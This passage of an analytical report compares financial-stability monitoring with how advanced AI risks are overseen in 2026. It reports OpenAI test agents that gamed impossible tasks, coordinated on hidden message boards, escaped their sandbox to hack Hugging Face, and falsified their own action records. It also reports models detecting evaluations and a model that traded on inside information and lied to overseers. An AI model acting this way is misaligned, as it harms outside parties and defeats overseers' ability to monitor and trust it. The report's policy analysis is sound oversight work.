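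The objection that public support prevented the test is therefore mostly wrong about March, when capital kept the banks from becoming another source of panic. It is right about loan losses, because public money then kept the banks from finding out how much they could lose.

The rest of the system did worse. The Office of Financial Research defines financial stability as the system's ability to keep providing basic functions under stress without emergency help from the central bank or taxpayers. The Treasury market plainly failed that standard. In a speech republished by the BIS, Logan said the Fed bought about $1.6 trillion of Treasuries and $700 billion of mortgage securities from March to June.

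### Repairs and the strain of April 2025

Several later changes addressed problems that March 2020 had exposed.

| Year | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The Fed made repo lending to dealers and banks, and to foreign central banks, permanent | Holders selling Treasuries because they could not borrow against them |
| 2023 | The SEC ended the rule that tied money market funds' fees and withdrawal limits to their liquid assets | Investors leaving early to avoid being trapped |
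| 2023 | The SEC required large hedge funds to report extreme losses and margin calls within 72 hours | Quarterly filings that arrived too late |
| 2024–2025 | The OFR began collecting daily data on uncleared repo | No regular view of much hedge fund borrowing |

The permanent repo loans should help most in a cash shortage like the one in September 2019, and they give foreign central banks an alternative to selling bonds. They do less for a dealer that has no room on its balance sheet for more bonds.

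The Treasury market came under strain again in April 2025, after President Trump announced broad tariffs on April 2. The ten-year yield rose by about half a percentage point in the week of April 7, while share prices swung sharply. Investors again worried that leveraged hedge funds were being forced to sell. The Fed made no emergency purchases. The pressure eased after the government paused most of the tariffs on April 9.

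Officials were better equipped to follow this episode. By then securities dealers were sending the OFR daily reports on uncleared repo, so staff could in principle check whether hedge funds were losing their funding without waiting months for filings. The reports did not yet cover every large participant and would not by themselves have shown margin calls on derivatives. The strain was too brief, and too mild compared with March 2020, to show whether better data would have led officials to act sooner.

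## How the risks of advanced AI are watched in late 2026

Since July 2025, US rules have required the main participants in the uncleared repo market to report their trades to the OFR every day. There seems to be no equivalent for the most capable AI systems. The companies that build them hold most of the information and decide how much of it to share.

People who monitor advanced AI want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and whether it might act against its developer's intentions, which researchers call misalignment. They also track how much AI is speeding up AI research, because faster research leaves less time to deal with the other problems. Much of the evidence comes from inside AI companies, where staff use some models that are never released to the public.

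| Source of information | Who decides on access | How often it arrives | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | The company | Every three to six months | The latest month; anything the company redacts |
| OpenAI's measures of research speed | The company | September and November 2026 | Comparable figures from other companies |
| Review of four companies by METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Each company | First covered February and March 2026; repeat tentatively planned for late 2026 | Whatever a company removes |
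| Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute | Each company | Before some releases | Most use inside the companies |
| Evaluations by the European Commission | The Commission, by law | When it chooses, since August 2026 | Possibly research inside the companies |

### What the companies report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "system card" of test results with each model it releases. In February 2026 it began issuing risk reports, which also assess its security and other safeguards. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so the model might never have had a system card.

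In its August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. It had the same problem in February, when its judgement of how far its models could automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The staff knew the models well, but a survey of 16 employees is weak evidence for a conclusion about their own employer.

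Anthropic also writes the thresholds that its models must stay below. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give dangerous people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be a better test of serious danger, but a reader who learns only that a model is below the threshold cannot tell whether the danger has grown since the last report.

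Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside review of these reports but had not done so by August. The report published on August 14 covered events up to July 15. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier.

OpenAI has published figures on how much its own researchers rely on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the measures in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*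 (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are useful, and few outsiders could have produced them. But OpenAI chose the measures. In the September edition, it also used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI says overall progress will probably be slower than such metrics suggest, and it thinks the law should require AI companies to track this publicly.

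The September figures also show how activity can shift to areas a monitor isn't tracking. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a then-unreleased model, and the computing power used to train and test Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models offset about 85 percent of that decline. Anyone watching only Astra would have concluded that research had slowed sharply, much as analysts who tracked dealers' unsecured debt after 1990 missed the growth of repo.

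### Outside evaluators

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the broadest look that outsiders have had at models inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected the risk to grow within months.

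METR discloses that a company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, and that the company could remove such information from the report. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though such comparisons gave the 2009 bank stress test much of its value.

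METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments, but it says they give it free access to models. Its staff acknowledge that they need good relations with the companies and that this affected some of their decisions. A bank examiner with a legal right of entry depends less on the bank's goodwill.

In November OpenAI began a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on its premises. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. But the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

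More access would not solve every problem, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test.

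### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, without the safeguards it puts on its public products. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

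The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then repairs the affected system and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
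| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and says so publicly |
| July 29 | Outside investigators arrive at OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own role. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a task that would usually take days. They could reconstruct what the attacker had done but could not tell whose model it was. OpenAI had that missing information. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel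 some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI could have known much sooner what the agents were doing on the message board, because one team had seen it in May. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board, so they repaired the system without understanding what the agents had been doing there. Similarly, New York Fed staff were worried about AIG in August 2008, but their concerns seem not to have reached the bank's leaders.

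OpenAI also had automated monitors to scan models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not turned them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation. The same concern applies to the heat maps that analysts tested on the crisis they had used to choose the indicators.

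### What the investigators could see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for a total of six days on its premises between July 29 and August 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they could examine only the period from July 7 to 13. METR writes that the permitted period began on June 26, but that virtually all the records they read dated from July 7 or later.

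OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did and wrote. After the investigators pointed out gaps in this selection, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators believe these cover slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board.

Their main findings were:

- About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack.
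- About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.
- The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.
- Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries, but the investigators found no falsification on a larger scale.

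METR's finding about motive changed the public account. In its first statement on July 21, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. The finding suggests that agents may also attack outside systems to learn how to fool whoever is grading them. If obtaining solutions had been the only motive, hiding them better would have removed most of the reason to break in.

The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems between July 13 and 19. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also ran about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The reviewing agents made mistakes and often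 accepted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. OpenAI could remove private information from the report, but METR says that OpenAI made no undisclosed removals that were important to the conclusions.

The investigators had richer evidence than the Fed had in 2008. They could read the agents' reasoning, whereas the Fed's teams inside the investment banks had to take the firms' asset values on trust. But the Fed could survey banks' exposure to Bear Stearns within days, partly because it already supervised those banks. METR published its findings four weeks after its first visit and more than six weeks after the attack, which had developed in about four days. A report on that schedule can explain an incident, but it comes too late to help anyone stop it.

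OpenAI has since required that models' reasoning be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had no such deadline and spent seven months preparing an informal agreement. But OpenAI wrote this rule for itself and can change it.

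### What the law allows and might add

Other companies have had similar incidents, and outsiders have struggled to learn the details. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and dates the review covered, or whether it could confirm no other incidents had occurred. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

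The European Commission has stronger powers, which took effect on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the break-in. The EU's AI Act now lets it evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. A fine can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

It is uncertain whether the law covers internal testing, where the break-in started. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption applies to this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission can examine a model that a company sells but perhaps not a more capable one that only its staff use. The question may be answered soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

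Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
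| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against others; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

A requirement for approval before release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of hearing about the message board in May, if they could see internal tests and talk to the staff running them. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and METR expects the risk to change within months.

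### Warnings from financial-stability bodies

Financial regulators have begun to treat advanced AI as a possible source of the next crisis. The most prominent warning is the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, published on August 31, 2026. Andrew Bailey, who wrote it, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and is governor of the Bank of England. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* notes that his previous two letters concentrated on other subjects, such as the Middle East conflict and private credit.

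Bailey's most immediate concern is cyberattacks. He warns that advanced AI could change their speed, scale and cost enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. Bailey is also worried about the sector's dependence on a handful of technology providers, Seers reports for Reuters. If ten banks run their payments through one provider and an attack shuts it down, all ten stop paying at once. Firms waiting for that money may then miss their own payments. The banks' capital would be of little immediate use because they could not send the money they had.

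The letter's other, more familiar concern is that investors have borrowed more to buy shares while high share prices depend heavily on optimism about AI. The Financial Stability Board (2026) says in its press release that this combination could amplify a future fall in the market. Monitors can follow this risk fairly well because share prices are public and the Federal Reserve already tracks the debt that companies issue to pay for computing power.

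They have much less information about cyber risk, which depends partly on what unreleased models can do. Bailey asks governments to support the safe release of AI models, but Out-Law News quotes him as saying that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage the models' development and use. The Financial Stability Board says only that it is looking at what it can do within its mandate.

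In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have said in a joint statement that firms should be able to recover quickly from attacks and should consider AI-enabled defences that can match the speed of AI-driven attacks. Hugging Face's experience shows that using AI for defence takes preparation. When its staff first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff had to switch to a freely available model on their own computers, and Hugging Face now advises others to have one tested and ready before an incident.

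## Which lessons carry over to AI

People who want closer oversight of AI have proposed AI versions of bank stress tests, capital rules, the securities industry's self-regulator and the board that writes accounting standards. Each would give outsiders something they now lack, but the financial originals had weaknesses that the AI versions could repeat.

### A stress test for AI models

An AI regulator that copied the 2009 bank test would run the same scenario on every leading company's models and publish the results side by side. It would also decide beforehand what a company that did badly would have to fix, and by when. METR's review of four AI companies came fairly close to this, but METR avoided comparing the companies and could not order them to make changes.

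In an essay on stress tests written for people who evaluate AI, Judge emphasizes that such tests depend on the conditions at the time. In early 2009 regulators could base the adverse scenario on hardships the economy was already facing, but in a calm year they have to imagine those hardships. AI testers can now base a scenario on the Hugging Face break-in, much as New York Fed staff used Bear Stearns's last days to model a run. Such a test would mostly show whether the same thing could happen again.

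Judge also argues that regulators could be rigorous in 2009 because the Treasury had money for any bank that failed the stress test. An AI regulator would have a different reason to hesitate. Publishing a flaw in one model would not start a run on the safe ones, but it may show attackers how to exploit the flaw before anyone has fixed it. The regulator would therefore need a way to get the model repaired or withdrawn before publishing the result.

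AI testers have the same reason as the Fed to keep their tests secret, since a company that knows the questions can train its model on them. But a company that lost months of sales because its model failed a test would demand to see how the testers reached the result, as the banks did once the Fed's test set their capital requirements. Testers could compromise by publishing the standards and the scoring method but keeping the tasks secret, as examination boards do.

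### Buffers that grow with the model

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 proposal, covers the models that AI companies use internally, including those they never release. It starts from two problems that also troubled bank regulators before 2008. Finding a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and checking models one at a time can miss a risk that is building across the industry.

Companies would send structured reports to a government clearinghouse about dangerous capabilities, signs that a model can act on its own, and security breaches. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a working group that can defend the area concerned. For example, a report that a model had become good at breaking into payment systems might go to a group of bank security staff. The OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May would have had somewhere outside the company to report it,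 though the team would still have had to realise that the board mattered.

The proposal also adapts the capital rules, which require a bank with more risky assets to hold more capital. An AI company that scaled up its models faster would automatically have to apply stronger safeguards. Regulators would set these safeguards based on the computing power at risk, the hours testers have spent attacking the models, and a score for how reliably the models stay aligned.

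Suppose the rule required 1,000 hours of testing for every unit of risk-weighted computing power. A company that grew from 2 units to 6 would need 6,000 hours of testing instead of 2,000, and could not use the larger model freely until testers had finished. This would be better than letting the company decide for itself when it had tested enough.

But testing hours protect a company less dependably than capital protects a bank. A bank with $5 billion of capital can absorb a $3 billion loss whether the loss comes from mortgages, fraud or something nobody thought of. Six thousand hours of testing help only if the testers look for the right problems. Companies may also be tempted to meet an easily counted requirement with little effort, for example by repeating tests they know their models will pass.

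### A watchdog modelled on Wall Street's

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a nongovernmental body that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the SEC supervises it. In July 2026, two plans for an AI version appeared within days of each other, and they are easy to confuse.

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a new body to test AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to do so to release a model in the United States. Hassabis wants the industry to pay for the body.

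The other plan came from the Trump administration. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, confirms that Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The report says it was unclear who would fund the regulator or what it would test, so only Hassabis's plan is known to be industry-funded. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order for a self-regulatory body circulated inside the administration but went no further.

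Six American companies instead agreed with the government on a looser set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NPR, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

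| | Who would check the companies | Who would supervise the checkers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's plan | An industry-funded standards body | The federal government | Proposal |
| Administration's plan | A new regulator | The SEC, in the July version | Draft order reported stalled |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Each company's board | Signed; auditors due by December 31 |

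Stan (2026) reports the deadline for hiring auditors in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and also reports that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors are therefore due before the standards they would presumably check.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, had already raised this problem in September in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that inspectors are of little use without a written standard to inspect against, and recommends the accounting profession's solution. An international accounting committee began in 1973 under the profession's control. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee changed, and in 2001 it separated from the firms that had funded it. Its members now work full-time, have given up their firm affiliations and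 are paid by a foundation they do not control. More than 140 jurisdictions require its standards.

That history shows that an industry body can become fairly independent, but it may take 28 years and a regulator willing to withhold recognition. Good standards also do not guarantee honest accounts. Lehman Brothers had outside auditors but still used Repo 105 to make its borrowing look smaller.

All these plans raise a serious concern about who pays the evaluators. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they created, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. It recommends that the writing of safety standards be funded only from outside the industry, while AI companies could help fund shared testing equipment.

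Compulsory membership would remove part of the conflict, because a company that disliked its result could not move to a more lenient checker. Most leading AI companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but membership is voluntary. The forum also has no legal authority or government oversight, according to Lawfare. Graham Steele accepts that self-regulation could be part of AI policy but argues that it must never replace public oversight (Steele 2026, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*).

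The problem with public oversight in the United States is political control. Gadinis writes that since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The Fed could publish bad results about large banks partly because a president could not easily stop it. A new AI agency would be more like the Office of Financial Research, which lost most of its staff when the Treasury came to value it less.

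### The argument for building early

Many of these proposals rest on a broader argument from 2008, that governments should build the capacity to monitor AI before an emergency. The argument needs four premises:

- Missing information was what hurt officials in 2008.
- Standing monitors supply such information.
- Officials who have the information act on it.
- The next emergency will resemble what the monitors measure.

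Missing information hurt officials in 2008, especially about AIG and the links between firms. But it does not explain why the House voted down the $700 billion bailout, or why the Fed required nothing of Lehman after seeing the results of tests of whether it could survive a run. The premise that officials lack information fits AI well, because governments today know little about AI companies except what the companies choose to share.

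Most of the facts that officials lacked in 2008 were known to someone, but some of the missing facts about AI are not known to anyone. Banks knew what AIG had promised them, and somebody only had to ask them and add up the answers. OpenAI, by contrast, could hand over every record it has of the July break-in and still be unable to say exactly how training had produced the agents' behaviour. Finding out facts like these requires research, and reporting rules cannot replace it.

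Standing monitors do supply information in finance, but they have often been slow. The Office of Financial Research got its legal powers in 2010 but did not have full reporting on uncleared repo until 2025. The teams that entered the investment banks in March 2008 had hardly any formal powers, yet they were seeing daily cash figures within weeks. An AI model can be out of date within months, so monitors working inside AI companies look more useful than a data collection that takes years to design.

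Since January, according to Gadinis, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Reports on that schedule can help other companies learn from an incident, but they may come too late to help during one, since the attack on Hugging Face developed in about four days. The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that a one-time certificate loses its value when the system keeps changing.

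In finance, officials often had information but failed to act on it, as with Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank. Action followed more reliably where officials had set the consequences in advance. In 2009, a bank with a capital shortfall had six months to fill it, and today a bank whose capital falls into its buffer must automatically limit its dividends.

With AI, by contrast, officials have sometimes acted fast, though the record is short. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these steps excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, Claims Journal reports. Companies have also held back models on their own, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a new one on September 28, according to NPR.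 The greater danger may therefore be that officials improvise a response to a warning about AI, rather than that they ignore it.

Rules agreed in advance would help with both problems, but they have to allow for false alarms. If a warning measure gives 9 correct alarms and 22 false ones, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct response is more than 22/9, or about 2.4, times the harm of a false alarm. Pausing an internal test for an afternoon easily meets that standard, but withdrawing a model that millions of people use might not. It therefore makes sense to automate the minor, reversible steps and leave the more disruptive ones to people.

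The assumption with the worst record is that the next emergency will resemble what monitors measure. In 2006 the Treasury was thinking of hedge funds and the crisis of 1998. The OFR's contagion index measured what would happen if a big bank defaulted, but none did in March 2020. The annual stress test assumed a recession with low interest rates, but Silicon Valley Bank failed because rates rose. Emergency programmes stayed useful much longer than indicators did, and the Fed could reuse in 2020 what it had invented in 2008.

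AI monitoring could easily repeat this mistake. The body Hassabis proposes would test models before release, so it would have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Danger could also come from firms that build no models. An INSEAD Knowledge article on lessons from finance warns that smaller companies' applications could create major risks in areas such as critical infrastructure. If the financial record is a guide, staff with access, working contacts and tested ways to shut something down are likely to stay useful longer than any particular list of dangerous capabilities.

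### What AI lacks and what it has

Bank supervisors can measure a shortfall in a common unit, dollars of capital. In 2009 they told Regions Financial to add $2.5 billion, and the bank knew exactly what it had to do. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations finds no settled science for assessing advanced AI. Models get top scores on existing tests, and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. If a model scored 72 out of 100 for alignment, nobody could say how much harm the missing 28 points represented or how to make them up.

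Capital ratios were also falsely reassuring, since Bear Stearns and Silicon Valley Bank both looked well capitalised when they failed. An agreed measure of AI risk could mislead in the same way. But capital ratios at least let regulators compare firms, set a minimum and check whether each firm met it.

AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. A central bank can often stop a run by lending newly created money, but no comparable measure can undo the theft of a model or the release of a pathogen. Those who monitor AI therefore have a stronger case than bank supervisors for acting before the evidence is clear.

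The closest thing to an emergency facility may be early access for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Gadinis writes that the company widened access in July, after the federal government approved. The delay gave the partners time to find and repair weaknesses, which is useful before an attack but cannot reverse one.

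No one can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past ones. Even three years of using highly capable agents without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety. If the true risk were 30 percent a year, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of getting through three years without one (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Researchers of financial crises also complain about small samples, but they have several centuries of bank runs to study.

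Smaller incidents are more common than disasters and can partly make up for the shortage of disasters to study. Anthropic's review found three such incidents in 141,006 test runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 21, enough to show which safeguards fail most often. These incidents would reveal less about rare disasters, which may happen in other ways.

The small number of leading AI companies makes them easier to monitor than the financial system. Bear Stearns traded with thousands of firms, and the 2009 stress test covered 19 banks. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. A government could realistically keep a team of evaluators inside every leading American AI company. Hiring the evaluators might be harder, since the Council on Foreign Relations notes that people who can test these systems well increasingly work for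 private firms.

That advantage holds only within one country. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as rivalling more expensive American systems. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. INSEAD Knowledge argues for international coordination, as in finance, to stop companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

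Bank stress tests are somewhat encouraging. Other countries adopted them without a treaty, apparently because the American test of 2009 had worked so well. But the temptation to relax the rules is probably stronger for AI. Making banks hold more capital also protects a country from its own banks, while delaying its own AI models does less to protect it from models developed elsewhere.

### Banks that adapt and models that suspect a test

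Banks adapted to the stress test by changing what they owned, for example by buying short-term options that would pay off in the Fed's scenario. AI companies can similarly train a model on the kinds of questions evaluators ask. In both cases people are gaming the test, and an examiner can respond by changing the questions without warning.

A model that can detect signs of a test presents a different problem. It may detect that the setting is artificial even if it has never seen the questions, so new questions in the same sort of setting do not help much. The bank's option also gave some protection until it expired, whereas a model that behaves well only under observation gives its users none.

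The size of the resulting error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 percent of ordinary tasks but in only 1 percent of those it classifies as tests, and that it classifies 90 percent of the evaluators' tasks as tests. The evaluators will observe misbehaviour in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 percent of cases, about a third of the rate in ordinary tasks. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

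Evaluators could look separately at the tests in which the model showed no suspicion that it was being tested. This would give the right answer only if those tests were otherwise typical and the model's written reasoning revealed every suspicion it had. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in a test, which left few other cases to compare. The 96 percent also does not show how much the model's behaviour changed, because a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it or acting on it.

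Bank supervisors faced a milder form of this problem and dealt with it by supplementing the annual test with examiners who read banks' records. The most useful warnings about Silicon Valley Bank came from these examiners. The equivalent for AI is to monitor what models do in ordinary work. OpenAI now requires this for many internal uses, but outsiders would need access to the monitoring records to judge whether models behave as well in ordinary work as they do in tests.

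### AI as an analyst for officials

Officials in 2008 often had too little time as well as too little data. AI could help with the lack of time. On the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy, a team with the right documents could have used today's models to read AIG's swap contracts, sort them by counterparty and add them up within hours. Hugging Face's staff used AI similarly to analyse the July attack. This work doesn't require a model to predict anything, and people can check a sample of the results against the contracts.

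Some economists want to go further. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that financial authorities will need their own AI because private firms' AI will make crises faster. Their model has investors who must decide whether to run or stay, and a crisis occurs if more of them get out than the financial system can withstand. AI investors always get out in time if they try, while humans succeed only with probability p. A crisis follows whenever the system's strength is below this threshold:

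θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, c is the cost of staying, and b is the payoff from staying if there is no crisis, before subtracting c. The system's strength is the share of investors whose exit it can survive. If c is half of b and humans succeed 60 percent of the time, the threshold rises with the share of AI investors.

| Share of AI investors | Threshold |
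|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% |
| Half | 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 40% |
| All | 0.5 × 1 = 50% |

A system that can survive the exit of 35 percent of investors is safe in the first row but not in the other two, even though no investor is more pessimistic and no asset is riskier in those rows. The model leaves out ways AI might calm markets. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI will smooth out small disturbances but make large ones worse.

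One proposal is to link the authorities' AI directly to that of private firms. Officials considering an intervention could query every firm's system for its likely response, send the combined effect back to the systems, and repeat the process until the responses stopped changing much. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but it had only two rounds and took much longer than an exchange between AI systems would. The links could fill a gap in the Fed's annual stress test, which leaves out how one bank's reaction affects the others.

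However, the answers might be unreliable. Lehman passed a run test by using its own assumptions, and a firm's AI could do the same for the firm. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which researchers told a language model to make profits and obey securities law. The model traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers about it.

They also want central banks to set up lending facilities that open automatically when prices fall by a set amount. If AI traders know that the central bank will step in after a 10 percent fall, they gain nothing from a strategy that pays only after a 15 percent fall. But officials would have to choose the remedy in advance. A facility designed after the repo strain of September 2019 would probably have offered repo loans, which did little to help in March 2020.

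Danielsson and Uthemann think AI will not be very helpful in predicting or preventing crises. A system trained on past data cannot learn how the next set of politicians and regulators will react, because the data doesn't include their reactions. Danielsson and Uthemann also fear that institutions will come to trust AI because it succeeds at routine tasks, and then rely on it in a crisis, when it is least dependable. The missing data most clearly limits systems that look for patterns in old crises, and is less of a problem for a general-purpose model that reads new contracts and works out who owes what.

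*AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis* (Gilson, 2026) describes a model that Antonio Coppola of Stanford and Christopher Clayton of Yale trained on 14 years of data about which investors held which assets. The training data ended in 2019, yet the model accurately predicted how investors traded during the crash of 2020. It can also assess new investors or assets without retraining.

This is some evidence that past crises can teach us about later ones, because investors' habits and holdings apparently weren't new even though the pandemic was. The model predicted what investors would do in a crash, but not that a crash was coming. Its predictions would have been valuable in March 2020, when Fed staff knew roughly who was selling but not how much more they might sell.

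Coppola and Clayton are cautious about using such predictions to choose a policy. A model trained on investors' behavior under current rules may be wrong once the rules change. For example, data from before the money market fund reforms could not have shown how investors would react to the new withdrawal fees. They therefore want officials to combine predictions with economic theory about cause and effect.

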